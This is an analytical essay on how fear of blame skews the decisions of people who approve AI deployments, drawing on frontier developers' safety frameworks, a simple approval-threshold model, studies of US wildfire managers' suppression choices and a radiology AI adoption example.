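# Blame and Caution: The Incentives of People Who Approve AI Deployments

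## Who approves AI systems for release, and the two mistakes they can make

AI deployment approval is how an organisation decides whether an AI system may be used, by whom, and with what safeguards. At the companies that build the most capable models, the process has two main roles. Reviewers assess the safety evidence and advise the approver, an executive or committee that makes the final decision. Most of these companies have published a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before release.

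An approver can go wrong by releasing a system that does more harm than good, or by holding back one that would have done more good than harm. People rarely get equal blame for the two mistakes, and the prospect of blame can change what they decide. Researchers have studied this effect among wildfire managers, who face a similar choice between putting a fire out and letting it burn for the good it does.

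### How the large developers decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold if it would create a new route to such harm. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

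Staff first run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a set of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests before deciding. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them too weak and propose other terms. OpenAI's leadership is the approver, since it makes the final decision and may reject the group's recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

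It has become less clear who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leaders for cyber, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cyber. The reporting line matters because a tester's prospects depend on the person they report to. If OpenAI's account is right, that person's job is still safety.

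OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sets a far lower threshold for harm than the older framework does, at more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. OpenAI commits to writing down why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The board of its Irish company has oversight for EU purposes. The older framework remains in effect. Its April 2025 version seems to be the latest OpenAI has published, although eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) that the company was preparing another.

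Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it, usually along with some trusted outsiders. The two executives then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, learn of the decision afterwards. However, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the decision if the argument for going ahead rests largely on how little Anthropic's models add to the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

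Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. A smaller release may therefore rely on an earlier model's assessment.

Outsiders advise both companies. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The reviewers publish their opinion but have no veto. They get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so they may comment after the chief executive has decided. OpenAI has begun to host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's, under the terms of *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

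Under the frameworks they published in February 2025, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also leave the final decision to senior insiders. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve the plan for a model that nears a dangerous capability, though the company has since revised its framework. At Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Staff must first give them a written case, which must argue, among other things, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

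Organisations that buy AI systems also have to approve them for their own use. A hospital has to approve a model that will draft discharge notes, for example, and a tax office has to approve one that will pick returns for audit. These approvers often see less of the safety evidence than the developer does, but they know their own setting better. Governments or other third parties may eventually add another check on the developer, and Anthropic itself favours outside bodies that would judge whether a developer's case for safety is good enough.

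### Wrong approval and wrong delay

Releasing a system whose harms outweigh its benefits is a wrong approval, and holding back one whose benefits outweigh its harms is a wrong delay. Both definitions depend on what the system would actually do. Because the evidence about that is incomplete, even an approver who weighs it perfectly will sometimes make each mistake.

OpenAI risked both mistakes at once when it decided how to release GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. It slowed the release to add safety testing. On 3 September it opened Astra to a limited set of organisations, with ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).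 A wrong approval would have given attackers a tool that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Delaying Astra wrongly would have kept it from the people who defend those systems and from everyone who wanted it for other purposes. Even afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the extra weeks were worth it, because attacks that the added safeguards prevented leave little trace, as do flaws that defenders would have found in August.

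The Astra case also shows that approvers have more options than yes or no. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers first. In a staged release like this, the developer adds users or gives the system more freedom to act one step at a time, and each step depends on the one before. OpenAI also added an earlier check for Astra and similar models, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). This alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and it can block the model's use inside the company.

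An approver can sometimes reverse a decision to release a model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, listed what a developer can do after release: block certain users, limit how often people can call on the model, switch off features, forbid some uses, or shut the model down. Each lets the developer cut short the harm from a wrong approval. These measures work only while the developer controls access, so they are of little use once anyone can download the model. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a company may be reluctant to act for reputational, financial or legal reasons, or because customers have come to depend on the new capabilities. An approver who says yes because the model can be withdrawn later should therefore ask whether the company would actually withdraw it.

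### The approval threshold

A simple model shows how sure an approver should be that a system is safe before releasing it. The model treats the decision as a single choice between releasing and holding back. This leaves out staged release and further testing but captures the main trade-off.

Suppose a wrong approval costs society L and a wrong delay costs it B, each measured against the right decision in the same case. Let p be the probability that the system would do serious harm if released. Releasing costs L with probability p, so its expected cost is pL. Holding back costs B if the system would have been fine, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. The approver should release when the first is smaller:

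$$pL < (1-p)B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

The fraction on the right is the approval threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which an approver will still approve a system. It depends only on the ratio of L to B. If a wrong approval is 99 times as bad as a wrong delay (L = 99, B = 1), the threshold is 1/100, or 1%.

Suppose a harm would cost 200 billion dollars, which is in the range OpenAI calls severe, and a wrong delay would cost society 2 billion. The threshold is then about 1%. If the harm would cost only 1 billion dollars, the level at which OpenAI's newer framework begins to apply, and the cost of delay stays the same, the threshold rises to two in three. That looks reckless, partly because the calculation leaves out any deaths. But the example does show that no single "acceptable" probability can work for every kind of harm.

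Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a numerical threshold of this sort in its framework. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That test leaves out what is lost through delay, although the Safety Advisory Group is meant to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits justify the risks, which involves both L and B. Under either framework, somebody has to decide how small a risk is small enough, or how much benefit is enough.

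Anthropic's approver now has more room for such judgement. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Semafor called this a binary trigger in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced it with more flexible responses. Anthropic makes a serious argument for the change, which is that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace. But when a framework leaves more to the approver's judgement, the approver's incentives matter more.

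### When blame and cost come apart

An approver does not personally bear L or B. Let l be what they expect to lose from a wrong approval, compared with having held that system back. It might include their job, their reputation, a lawsuit or a bad conscience. Let b be what they expect to lose from a wrong delay, compared with having released. That might be a missed bonus, an angry chief executive, or the sight of a rival launching first. Both are expected losses, so a penalty that lands only one time in ten counts for a tenth of its size. An approver who thinks only of these costs makes the same calculation with different numbers, and their threshold is

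$$\frac{b}{b+l}$$

Real approvers presumably also care about how their mistakes affect society, so their threshold will fall somewhere between the two. The purely self-interested case shows the direction in which incentives shift it.

Keep society's costs at L = 99 and B = 1, and vary the approver's:

| Whose costs | Wrong approval | Wrong delay | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | 99 | 1 | 1% |
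| Approver who gets too little blame for harm | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Approver who gets too much blame for harm | 999 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Approver who gets equal blame for both | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The approver in the second row suffers four times as much for a wrong approval as for a wrong delay. But the harm from a wrong approval is 99 times as bad as the delay, so this person will still accept a risk twenty times higher than they should. Equal blame, which sounds fair, is worse still, because an approver would then release any system with slightly better than even odds of being safe.

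When harm is far worse than delay, blame for harm should be far heavier too, so unequal blame is not a fault in itself. The fault is a blame asymmetry, which is a mismatch between l/b, the ratio of blame for the two mistakes, and L/B, the ratio of the actual damage they do. In this example, an approver who would suffer 99 times as much for a wrong approval as for a wrong delay has no blame asymmetry. If l/b were 4, the asymmetry would push the approver towards release, and if it were 999, towards delay.

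An approver who is too lenient can do more damage than one who is too cautious. If a system has a 10% chance of serious harm, the approver with the 20% threshold releases it. The expected loss to society is then 9.9, compared with 0.9 if the system were held back, so the error adds 9 units. If a system has a 0.5% chance of serious harm, the approver with the 0.1% threshold holds it back. The expected loss is then just under 1, compared with about 0.5 if the system were released, so the error adds about half a unit. On a single decision, excess caution can never add more than B to the expected loss, while excess leniency can add almost L.

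The total loss also depends on how many systems fall between the right threshold and the approver's own, so this is not a general argument for caution. If a hundred systems each carry a 0.5% risk, the over-cautious approver blocks them all and society loses about 50 units, more than five times the loss from that one lenient release. B can also be large, for instance when the system would have saved lives.

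The threshold depends on the ratio of l to b, so harsher blame all round would not help. If both double, the threshold stays the same, though fewer people may want the job. For the approver with l = 4 and b = 1, one could raise l to 99 or cut b to about 0.04, for example by ending a launch bonus. For the approver with l = 999, one could lower l to 99 or raise b to about 10, so that needless delay has consequences they notice.

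All this depends on estimates of the four quantities, which are hard to make. An approver's decisions alone don't reveal their incentives. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough for it to carry on. The companies may have chosen differently because p differed, since they were judging different models behind different safeguards. They may also have disagreed about L and B, or their leaders may have had different things to lose.

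## What research on wildfire managers found

When lightning starts a fire on US federal land, the manager in charge can order full suppression, which means trying to put the fire out completely and as soon as possible. The manager can instead let it burn within limits for its benefits, such as clearing dead wood that would feed a later fire. This is a managed fire, called "wildland fire use" in older papers and "other than full suppression" in newer ones. Letting the wrong fire burn is like wrongly approving an AI deployment, and putting out a useful fire is like wrongly delaying one.

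For decades the US Forest Service did not let its managers choose between suppressing a fire and letting it burn. Under its "10 a.m. policy", crews aimed to put out every fire by the morning after it was reported. The agency began to let some fires burn in 1971, according to The Colorado Sun (2026), and federal policy later required managers to consider both options equally. *Managing Wildfire Events* (Wilson, Winter and colleagues, 2011) cites figures showing that managers still suppressed about 60% of lightning fires between 2002 and 2004 in the parts of Forest Service wilderness where plans allowed them to let fires burn.

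### Why putting out every fire makes later fires worse

When a crew puts out a forest fire, the dead wood, brush and small trees that would have burned stay in the forest, and more builds up. The next fire there is then likely to burn hotter and be harder to stop. Fire researchers call this the suppression paradox.

Suppression also changes which fires burn, because crews can usually stop mild fires but nobody can stop very intense ones. According to *Reform forest fire management* (2015), an article in *Science*, US crews stop 98% of wildfires before they reach 120 hectares, or about 300 acres. The 2% that escape often burn in extreme weather, and they account for 97% of firefighting costs and total area burned. Fighting every fire therefore removes the mild fires, which do the most good, and leaves the worst ones.

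In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) call this second effect the suppression bias. Unlike the paradox, it doesn't depend on fuel building up, so it begins at once. It is hard to measure in real forests because almost none have gone without suppression, so the researchers simulated it. They generated fires in sets of 1,000, gave each fire its own weather, and ran it under five policies. One policy was no suppression. Three were versions of the usual approach at different strengths, all of which remove mild fires more thoroughly than intense ones. The fifth, "progressive" suppression, let mild fires spread and fought intense ones harder.

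Under the strongest version of the usual approach, the share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled compared with no suppression. Average severity rose as much as it would from 102 years of climate change. As the climate dried, the area burned annually doubled every 14 years, compared with every 39 years under no suppression and every 44 under progressive suppression.

Suppression did reduce the total area burned at any given time, but it made the remaining fires more severe and the burned area grow faster. The 102 years come from a comparison with no suppression at all, which nobody proposes near a town. The figure is also based on the rapid warming of a high-emissions scenario, and with slower warming the same gap would equal more years. On the other hand, the model treats each fire as if no earlier fire had happened, so it leaves out the suppression paradox, which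 would add to the damage.

A manager can be right to put out any particular fire and still contribute to this problem, because the harm comes from many such decisions added together. Most of the people harmed will never know which past fire, if left to burn, might have spared them.

### How managers responded to invented fires

Wilson and colleagues tried to contact all 645 Forest Service staff whose positions gave them authority over how to handle a wildfire. The final sample of 206 included 172 line officers, who choose the strategy, and 34 incident command staff, who carry it out. On average, participants had worked in fire management for 22 years. Each read about three invented fires and said what they would do.

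The first fire put 100 homes at risk. One option was certain to save 25 of them. The other had a 25% chance of saving all 100 and a 75% chance of saving none, so both would save 25 homes on average. Half the managers read about homes saved and the other half about homes lost. The odds of choosing the certain option were about 18 times higher among those who read about homes saved. That could mean, for example, that three in four of them chose it, compared with one in seven of the other group. This is a very large effect for a change of wording. Whether managers imagined their own home among the 100 made no detectable difference.

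The second fire tested how managers weigh immediate danger against later danger. Their nine options ranged from a 10% chance of a catastrophic fire within one year and a 90% chance within ten, to a 90% chance within one year and a 10% chance within ten. The last option is impossible if taken literally, because a fire within one year is also a fire within ten, so the managers presumably read the second figure as the risk in the later years. When the goal was to protect people, property or an endangered species, more managers chose to reduce the near-term risk than the distant one. Many explained that they could plan for later fires and prevent them, which is a good reason if someone then does the planning. More experienced managers gave the distant risk more weight.

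The third fire, the most relevant here, burned in a wilderness area and threatened neither people nor private property. Managers first said how they had usually responded to such fires. Then they looked at a diagram of how each choice might affect the ecosystem, the agency's resources and its reputation, and made their decision. The odds of choosing suppression were about 35 times higher among those who usually suppressed such fires than among those who usually let them burn. The odds were also about 12% higher for each extra year in fire management.

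The figure of 35 is imprecise, because only 19 managers called suppression their usual response. The standard error that Wilson and colleagues report implies a range from roughly 7 to 170. The figure also doesn't show that habit caused the choice. A manager whose boss punishes escaped fires would choose suppression each time for that reason, even without a habit of doing so.

Some of the written comments suggest that kind of pressure. Among managers who chose suppression, 36% mentioned agency problems such as a lack of support, compared with 10% of those who let the fire burn. One manager wrote that officials "will take a beating from our politicians and media" if a managed fire goes badly, and that one failure erases 10,000 "atta-boys", or pats on the back. The number is an exaggeration, since taken literally it would give an approval threshold of 0.01%, but the comment is a first-hand account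 of a blame asymmetry.

### What managers expect to choose and what they would prefer

Calkin, Venn and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating US federal wildland fire managers' preferences toward competing strategic suppression objectives*, asked about outside pressure more directly. They surveyed 583 federal fire managers, most of them from the Forest Service. Each manager read about three invented fires burning in extreme weather, with homes and a valued watershed at risk. For each fire, they made four choices, each from a set of three strategies. The strategies varied in what they protected, their chance of success, how long the fire would last, how many hours crews would be exposed to danger, and cost, from $200,000 to $15 million.

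The managers answered each question twice. First they picked the strategy they would expect to choose, meaning the one that best met "community, agency leadership and political expectations" and complied with federal policy. Then they picked the one they would prefer if those expectations didn't matter, meaning the one with the best long-term results.

Other things equal, managers preferred cheaper strategies but expected to choose more expensive ones. The researchers estimated that each extra million dollars lowered the odds of preferring a strategy by about 10% and raised the odds of expecting to choose it by about 9%. When a set of strategies included monitoring the fire without trying to stop it, managers preferred that option 33.9% of the time but expected to choose it only 6.4% of the time.

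Calkin and colleagues suggest that if a fire escapes and does damage, a manager who has already spent heavily can argue in defence that it escaped despite every effort. Other possible explanations they consider are that officials simply like large budgets, or that $15 million was too little for anyone to worry about.

Fear of blame may not explain the whole gap. The managers gave both answers side by side, which encourages people to contrast what they would do with what their employer makes them do. "Expectations" also included the duty to follow federal policy and a community's reasonable wish to keep its homes. Even without these expectations, managers seemed to overprotect homes. In their preferred answers, they would spend nearly $4 million of public money to save $1 million worth of homes, although a home may be worth more to its owner than its market price.

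The gap was also smaller among agency administrators, the senior officials who set the strategy and so correspond most closely to approvers. They too preferred cheaper strategies, but in the choices they expected to make, they didn't clearly favor more expensive ones. Outside expectations seem to have made them stop caring about cost without making them want to spend more. This weaker result is probably the better one to apply to approvers.

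In *Risk Preferences in Strategic Wildfire Decision Making*, Wibbenmeyer, Hand and colleagues (2013) used the same survey to ask whether managers respond to risk in proportion to its size. They looked only at the strategies that managers expected to choose. If managers were minimising expected losses, a threat to 30 homes should have weighed six times as much as a threat to five, but in the fitted model it weighed only about a quarter more. Similarly, a 75% chance that the fire would reach the homes should have counted three times as much as a 25% chance, but the fitted weights imply that it counted only about a third more. Managers therefore reacted too strongly to small risks compared with large ones, and the researchers conclude that agencies could gain by committing fewer resources to low-risk fires.

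Blame could produce this pattern, because a manager who loses five homes may be in nearly as much trouble as one who loses thirty. But psychologists have found the same insensitivity to numbers and probabilities in many kinds of decisions, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

### Pressure on real fires

All the results above come from surveys, and people may behave differently when a fire is real. *Multiple social and environmental factors affect wildland fire response* (Daniels, Braziunas and colleagues, 2024) uses the daily reports that commanders filed on 374 fires in the northern Rocky Mountains between 2008 and 2013. Commanders reported full suppression on 42% of days. Nearby housing density was the factor most strongly associated with full suppression. Commanders also reported it more often early in the season and on fires that people had started, and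 less often on federally managed land.

Most of this looks like sensible management. Houses are a good reason to fight a fire, and crews are easier to get early in the season. Daniels and colleagues found no consistent sign of more suppression near expensive homes. One might expect to see that if political influence were driving decisions, because the owners of expensive homes tend to have better connections.

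In interviews, however, eight commanders and three other experts described reporting full suppression as a way to gain public support and reduce liability, even when the team had neither the capacity nor the intention to put out the whole fire. The reports may therefore overstate how much suppression took place. Commanders also felt they had no way to get credit for a fire they had rightly left to burn, and one said that they should get "a pat on the back" for it. The sample is too small to show how common these views are. Still, the interviewees described both halves of a blame asymmetry, in which managers take a risk by letting a fire burn but face no penalty for suppressing a useful one.

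Donovan, Prestemon and Gebert (2011) studied pressure from the press and politicians in *The effect of newspaper coverage and political pressure on wildfire suppression costs*. Coverage may increase spending, but large, expensive fires also attract reporters, so the researchers used a statistical method designed to separate the two effects. They found that both newspaper coverage and political pressure had a significant effect on costs. Calkin and colleagues, who describe this work, say that costs rose with the amount of coverage and the seniority of members of Congress.

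The working paper *The Effects of Sociopolitical Pressure on Wildfire Suppression Efforts in the U.S.* found more mixed results. It used major events just before a fire's discovery as a source of chance variation in how much coverage the fire got. More coverage led to significantly more personnel on the fire but had no significant effect on the use of aircraft. The aircraft result is a little surprising, since aircraft are the most visible way of fighting a fire.

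It is also unclear how press coverage would influence the person making the decision. González-Cabán and MacGregor (2019), in *Perception and management of sociopolitical risks on large fires*, found that 63% of the managers they asked had not come across media coverage of their fire at the time or could not recall any. The managers were more aware of politics, and about half the time they knew that influential people or groups were directly involved. Coverage may therefore affect decisions by leading elected officials and senior staff to put pressure on the manager or send more crews.

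Politicians have their own reasons to favour visible action. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. They studied disasters in general, not decisions about individual fires, but their finding suggests why a manager's political superiors might not defend a managed fire, since its main benefit is preventing a later disaster.

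Money could also explain part of the political effect. In the thesis *Burning Budgets*, Stein found that a state's spending on suppression depended partly on how many of its politicians sat on the House Appropriations Committee, which oversees the Forest Service's firefighting budget. Those politicians might be threatening managers with blame, but they might equally be securing federal money for their states.

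### How much of this is blame?

None of these studies isolated the effect of blame. To do that, a researcher would have to give managers identical fires and change only what happens to the managers afterwards, for example by promising half of them that their agency would defend them in public if a well-judged decision went wrong. Wilson and colleagues varied the wording of the options, the goal and the diagram. Calkin and colleagues varied whether outside expectations counted, but not the penalty for defying them.

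The managers in Wilson's study were risk-neutral on average, with 52% leaning towards caution and 48% towards risk. This is one of two findings that seem to count against blame as an explanation for their decisions, but people can fear blame without disliking risk. In the simple model of approval, the approver is also risk-neutral, yet still delays far too often when a wrong approval would harm them 999 times as much as a wrong delay. If managers are not cautious by temperament, something else must explain why they suppress so many fires, and that could be blame.

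The measure was also rough, because it rested on two questions about how likely managers were to take or avoid actions that others see as risky. In *Risk preferences, probability weighting, and strategy tradeoffs in wildfire management*, Hand, Wibbenmeyer and colleagues (2015) had managers choose between gambles that involved money, property damage and danger to firefighters. In that experiment the managers were risk-averse.

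The other finding is that only about 10% of managers called suppression their usual response to a wilderness fire. This is harder to dismiss, because if so few managers usually suppress fires, blame can have caused little over-suppression. However, managers actually suppressed 60% of lightning fires, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% figure. Wilson and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Their sample may have favoured supporters of managed fire, since the 107 non-respondents they reached by phone leaned more towards suppression. Some managers also evidently counted a fire as managed even if they might later decide to put it out.

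The rival explanations, framing and habit, also have problems. Framing strongly affects decisions, but not always in the same direction. Managers who read about losses were more willing to gamble, so framing can't by itself explain a steady preference for suppression. Habit can explain why that preference continues after a policy changes, but not how it began or why agencies have tolerated it. In this case, though, the old 10 a.m. policy could have started the preference even if blame played no part.

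Emergency funding is a stronger rival explanation, but it can't explain why the two answers that Calkin and colleagues collected differ, because it applied equally to both. Federal managers often pay for suppression from emergency and national funds instead of their own budgets, an arrangement that the economists Donovan and Brown proposed to change. This gives managers little reason to economise. If full suppression used up their own budgets, they would have at least some reason to resist the pressure to order it.

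Outside expectations probably push managers towards suppression. Blame is probably part of that pressure, because managers say so and their incentives are consistent with it. But nobody has measured how much it contributes, or shown that managers would let more fires burn if they faced no blame. Daniels and colleagues cite research suggesting that 2009 federal guidance, which gave managers more flexibility, shifted some responses away from full suppression. This suggests that managers respond to what their agency permits, though the guidance changed both the rules and the blame they were likely to face.

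### The Dragon Bravo Fire

On 4 July 2025, lightning started a fire on the North Rim of Grand Canyon National Park. Two days later, the park's superintendent decided to confine and contain it, according to the Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026). Under this strategy, crews use natural or built barriers to keep a fire within a set area. This is less than full suppression, but it differs from letting a fire burn for its benefits.

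The fire grew rapidly between 11 and 13 July. It destroyed the historic Grand Canyon Lodge, staff housing and other buildings. Crews fully contained it on 29 September, after it had burned 145,504 acres and cost about $141 million to suppress.

The department found that drought and extreme fire behaviour contributed, but that the most important causes were failures of leadership, preparation and coordination. Managers reaffirmed the strategy on 9 and 11 July without recording any reassessment of whether it could still work. During this period, the fire crossed a road that they had chosen as a control line. Their plan did not fully cover the developed area around the lodge. Approvals for retardant and heavy machinery came late, and managers didn't order enough of the extra crews available elsewhere. An assessment on 11 July suggested that the fire was already too much for local resources,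 but managers did not upgrade their response until 14 July.

The department called many of these problems foreseeable and preventable. It declined to fault individual employees and blamed weaknesses in how the National Park Service assigns authority and prepares for fires. For example, the superintendent had formal responsibility for the fire while running the park.

The original decision may have been a mistake, since the drought was well known by 6 July. But much of the damage seems to have come from not suppressing the fire sooner. Many of the managers Wilson and colleagues surveyed were comfortable with letting a fire burn because they could always suppress it later. At the Grand Canyon, managers formally had that option but used it too late. A developer's option to withdraw an AI model could fail in the same way, unless someone with the authority to order the withdrawal has decided in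 advance what would trigger it.

Managers who conclude that the superintendent should have reassessed sooner might handle the next managed fire better, but managers who conclude that anyone who chooses less than full suppression is likely to get into trouble will just have fewer managed fires.

### Full suppression in 2026

In 2026 the federal government returned to a presumption of full suppression for wildfires. Officials had previously had more discretion to let fires burn under supervision when no community was in danger, News From The States reported. Federal land managers defended the change by saying that a hot, dry winter had left much of the West parched, so it was imperative to contain fires before they got out of control.

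This argument is reasonable. A fire is more likely to escape in a dry year, so a manager whose approval threshold hasn't changed should still suppress more often. Crews may also be scarce later in the season. One commander told Daniels and colleagues that when several regions are burning at once, managers put out small fires they would leave alone in other years, because they may not have the people to deal with them once they grow. The argument supports a general presumption in favor of suppression less well, because that presumption also covers remote fires in mild conditions. According to Kreider and colleagues, those fires do the most to limit later damage.

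Some veteran wildfire leaders saw the change as a return to the 10 a.m. policy and worried about firefighters' safety. Four federal firefighters died in Colorado in June 2026, in one of several dangerous incidents that season, and critics feared that the administration's rhetoric was pushing crews to use aggressive tactics to meet its goals. The deaths don't prove that the policy was to blame, since firefighters also die under more permissive policies. But suppression does put crews in immediate danger, in addition to the ecological harm it causes later. In the survey by Calkin and colleagues, managers gave surprisingly little weight to the number of hours that crews would spend in danger.

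The loss of the Grand Canyon Lodge may have contributed to the policy, but longer-term changes also favored it. The timing fits, and people remember the loss of a famous building more than an overgrown forest. But the department published its review only in August 2026, when the debate over full suppression was already under way, so the review's detailed findings can't have been the starting point. According to Mountain Journal, a growing number of homes are on fire-prone land, and federal suppression costs passed $2 billion in 2017, six times as much as in the 1990s. In 2018, the Camp Fire killed more than 80 people in and around Paradise, California. An escaped fire does more damage when more people live near forests, so some extra caution is justified even if nobody fears blame.

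Political pressure also played a part, but it wasn't new. Many states already had full-suppression policies, and some had pressed the Forest Service to let fewer fires burn. Nosal, a former Forest Service worker who spent 15 years thinning forests, told The Colorado Sun that almost every administration she worked under had ruled out managed fires for at least one year. After such a dry winter, officials might well have done the same in 2026 even if the lodge hadn't burned down.

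## How to tell which way a reviewer is being pushed

Blame seems to push wildfire managers mostly towards suppression. People who approve AI systems work in more varied settings, and blame may push one of them towards release and another towards delay. We can find out which by estimating how much a wrong release and a wrong delay would each harm the person, and comparing the ratio of those harms with the ratio of the harms to society. The method also works for reviewers, because they too have something to lose.

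### Five questions to ask about each mistake

Ask the following about a wrong approval, and then again about a wrong delay:

1. Who would notice the mistake, and would they have a reason to speak up?
2. How soon would they notice?
3. Would anyone trace the mistake to this person?
4. What would it then cost this person in pay, promotion, reputation or legal trouble?
5. Would this person still hold the post?

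The answers give three numbers to multiply:

$$\text{personal cost} = \text{chance of discovery} \times \text{share of blame} \times \text{penalty}$$

The chance of discovery is the chance that someone notices the mistake and traces it to the decision early enough to affect the reviewer. The estimate therefore has to allow for delays and for people leaving. The share of blame is the part that would fall on the reviewer instead of on colleagues. The penalty is what the reviewer would lose if they took all the blame. Suppose a wrong approval has a 50% chance of being discovered in time, the reviewer would take 20% of the blame, and the full penalty is 100 units. The reviewer's expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 units.

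The results for the two mistakes are l and b in the approval threshold formula. The reviewer's incentives favour approval if l/b is lower than L/B, and delay if it is higher.

People often forget to ask who would notice a reviewer's mistake. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004) gives the example of a shop assistant who makes random mistakes when giving change. Customers who get too little can point it out, but those who get too much have no reason to, so a manager who relies on complaints will hear only about customers who were shortchanged. Similarly, a developer that fails to get a licence for its model knows what it has lost, but a patient the model would have helped probably doesn't.

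### A worked example from radiology

In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) of MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, built a model that includes the chance of discovery. Their main example is a hospital deciding whether its clinicians should use AI to help read scans for cancer.

In the example, one in five patients has cancer. The table below gives the results for 1,000 patients and the value Lehner and Yeo put on each result. They give a missed cancer −10, partly because missed diagnoses often lead to malpractice suits.

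| Result | With AI | Without AI | Value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 160 | 145 | 2 |
| Cancer missed | 40 | 55 | −10 |
| False alarm | 160 | 180 | −1 |
| Healthy patient cleared | 640 | 620 | 1 |
| Average value per patient | 0.40 | 0.18 | |

With the AI, clinicians find 80% of cancers instead of 72.5% and clear 80% of healthy patients instead of 77.5%. The average value, which economists call expected utility, more than doubles.

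These totals don't separate out the cases in which the AI changed the diagnosis, sometimes for the worse. Lehner and Yeo add credit or blame for those cases if someone finds out what the AI did, because people may react differently when the AI made the difference. Suppose a clinician misses a cancer, and people reviewing the case later conclude that the clinician would have found it without the AI. They may also decide that by deferring to a machine, the clinician neglected an ethical duty to make the final judgement, and a lawsuit could follow. Lehner and Yeo set this extra blame at −30, on top of the −10 for any missed cancer.

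| What the AI did | Patients per 1,000 | Credit or blame | Chance of discovery | Average effect per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a cancer the clinician would have missed | 25 | 5 | 1% | 0.001 |
| Led the clinician to miss a cancer | 10 | −30 | 80% | −0.240 |
| Led the clinician to raise a false alarm | 70 | −2 | 10% | −0.014 |
| Prevented a false alarm | 90 | 5 | 1% | 0.005 |

Hospitals routinely review missed cancers, so they have an 80% chance of discovering a miss caused by the AI. They have little reason to review correct diagnoses, so they have a 1% chance of discovering a success caused by the AI. Among 1,000 patients, the AI finds 25 cancers that clinicians would have missed and makes them miss 10 they would have found. On average, the hospital learns of 8 of these misses and 0.25 successes.

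Credit and blame together come to −0.248. Adding this to 0.40 leaves the decision maker with 0.152, less than the 0.18 from doing without the AI. Even a manager who counted the better diagnoses in full would have reason to reject the tool.

Now suppose the hospital learned of 80% of the cases in which the AI helped find a cancer, the same rate at which it learns of misses the AI caused. The decision maker's figure would rise to about 0.25, making adoption the better choice for the decision maker, although the AI would be no more accurate than before. Learning of about 24% of these successes would be enough to change the decision. If the hospital learned of 80% of these successes and 80% of the false alarms the AI prevented, the figure would be about 0.61.

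All the inputs are illustrative, as Lehner and Yeo stress, and the original result is close. It reverses if the blame for an AI-caused miss is −26 instead of −30. It also reverses if the manager shares that blame equally with the clinician, which would raise the figure to about 0.27. The example shows how a hospital could reject a better tool, but it doesn't show how often hospitals do.

The model also assumes that nobody blames a hospital for lacking the tool. That may be true while few hospitals have the tool, but it could change once most do. Suppose the hospital had a 4% chance of being blamed for each cancer the tool would have caught, with the same penalty of 30. Turning the tool down would then be slightly worse for the decision maker than adopting it.

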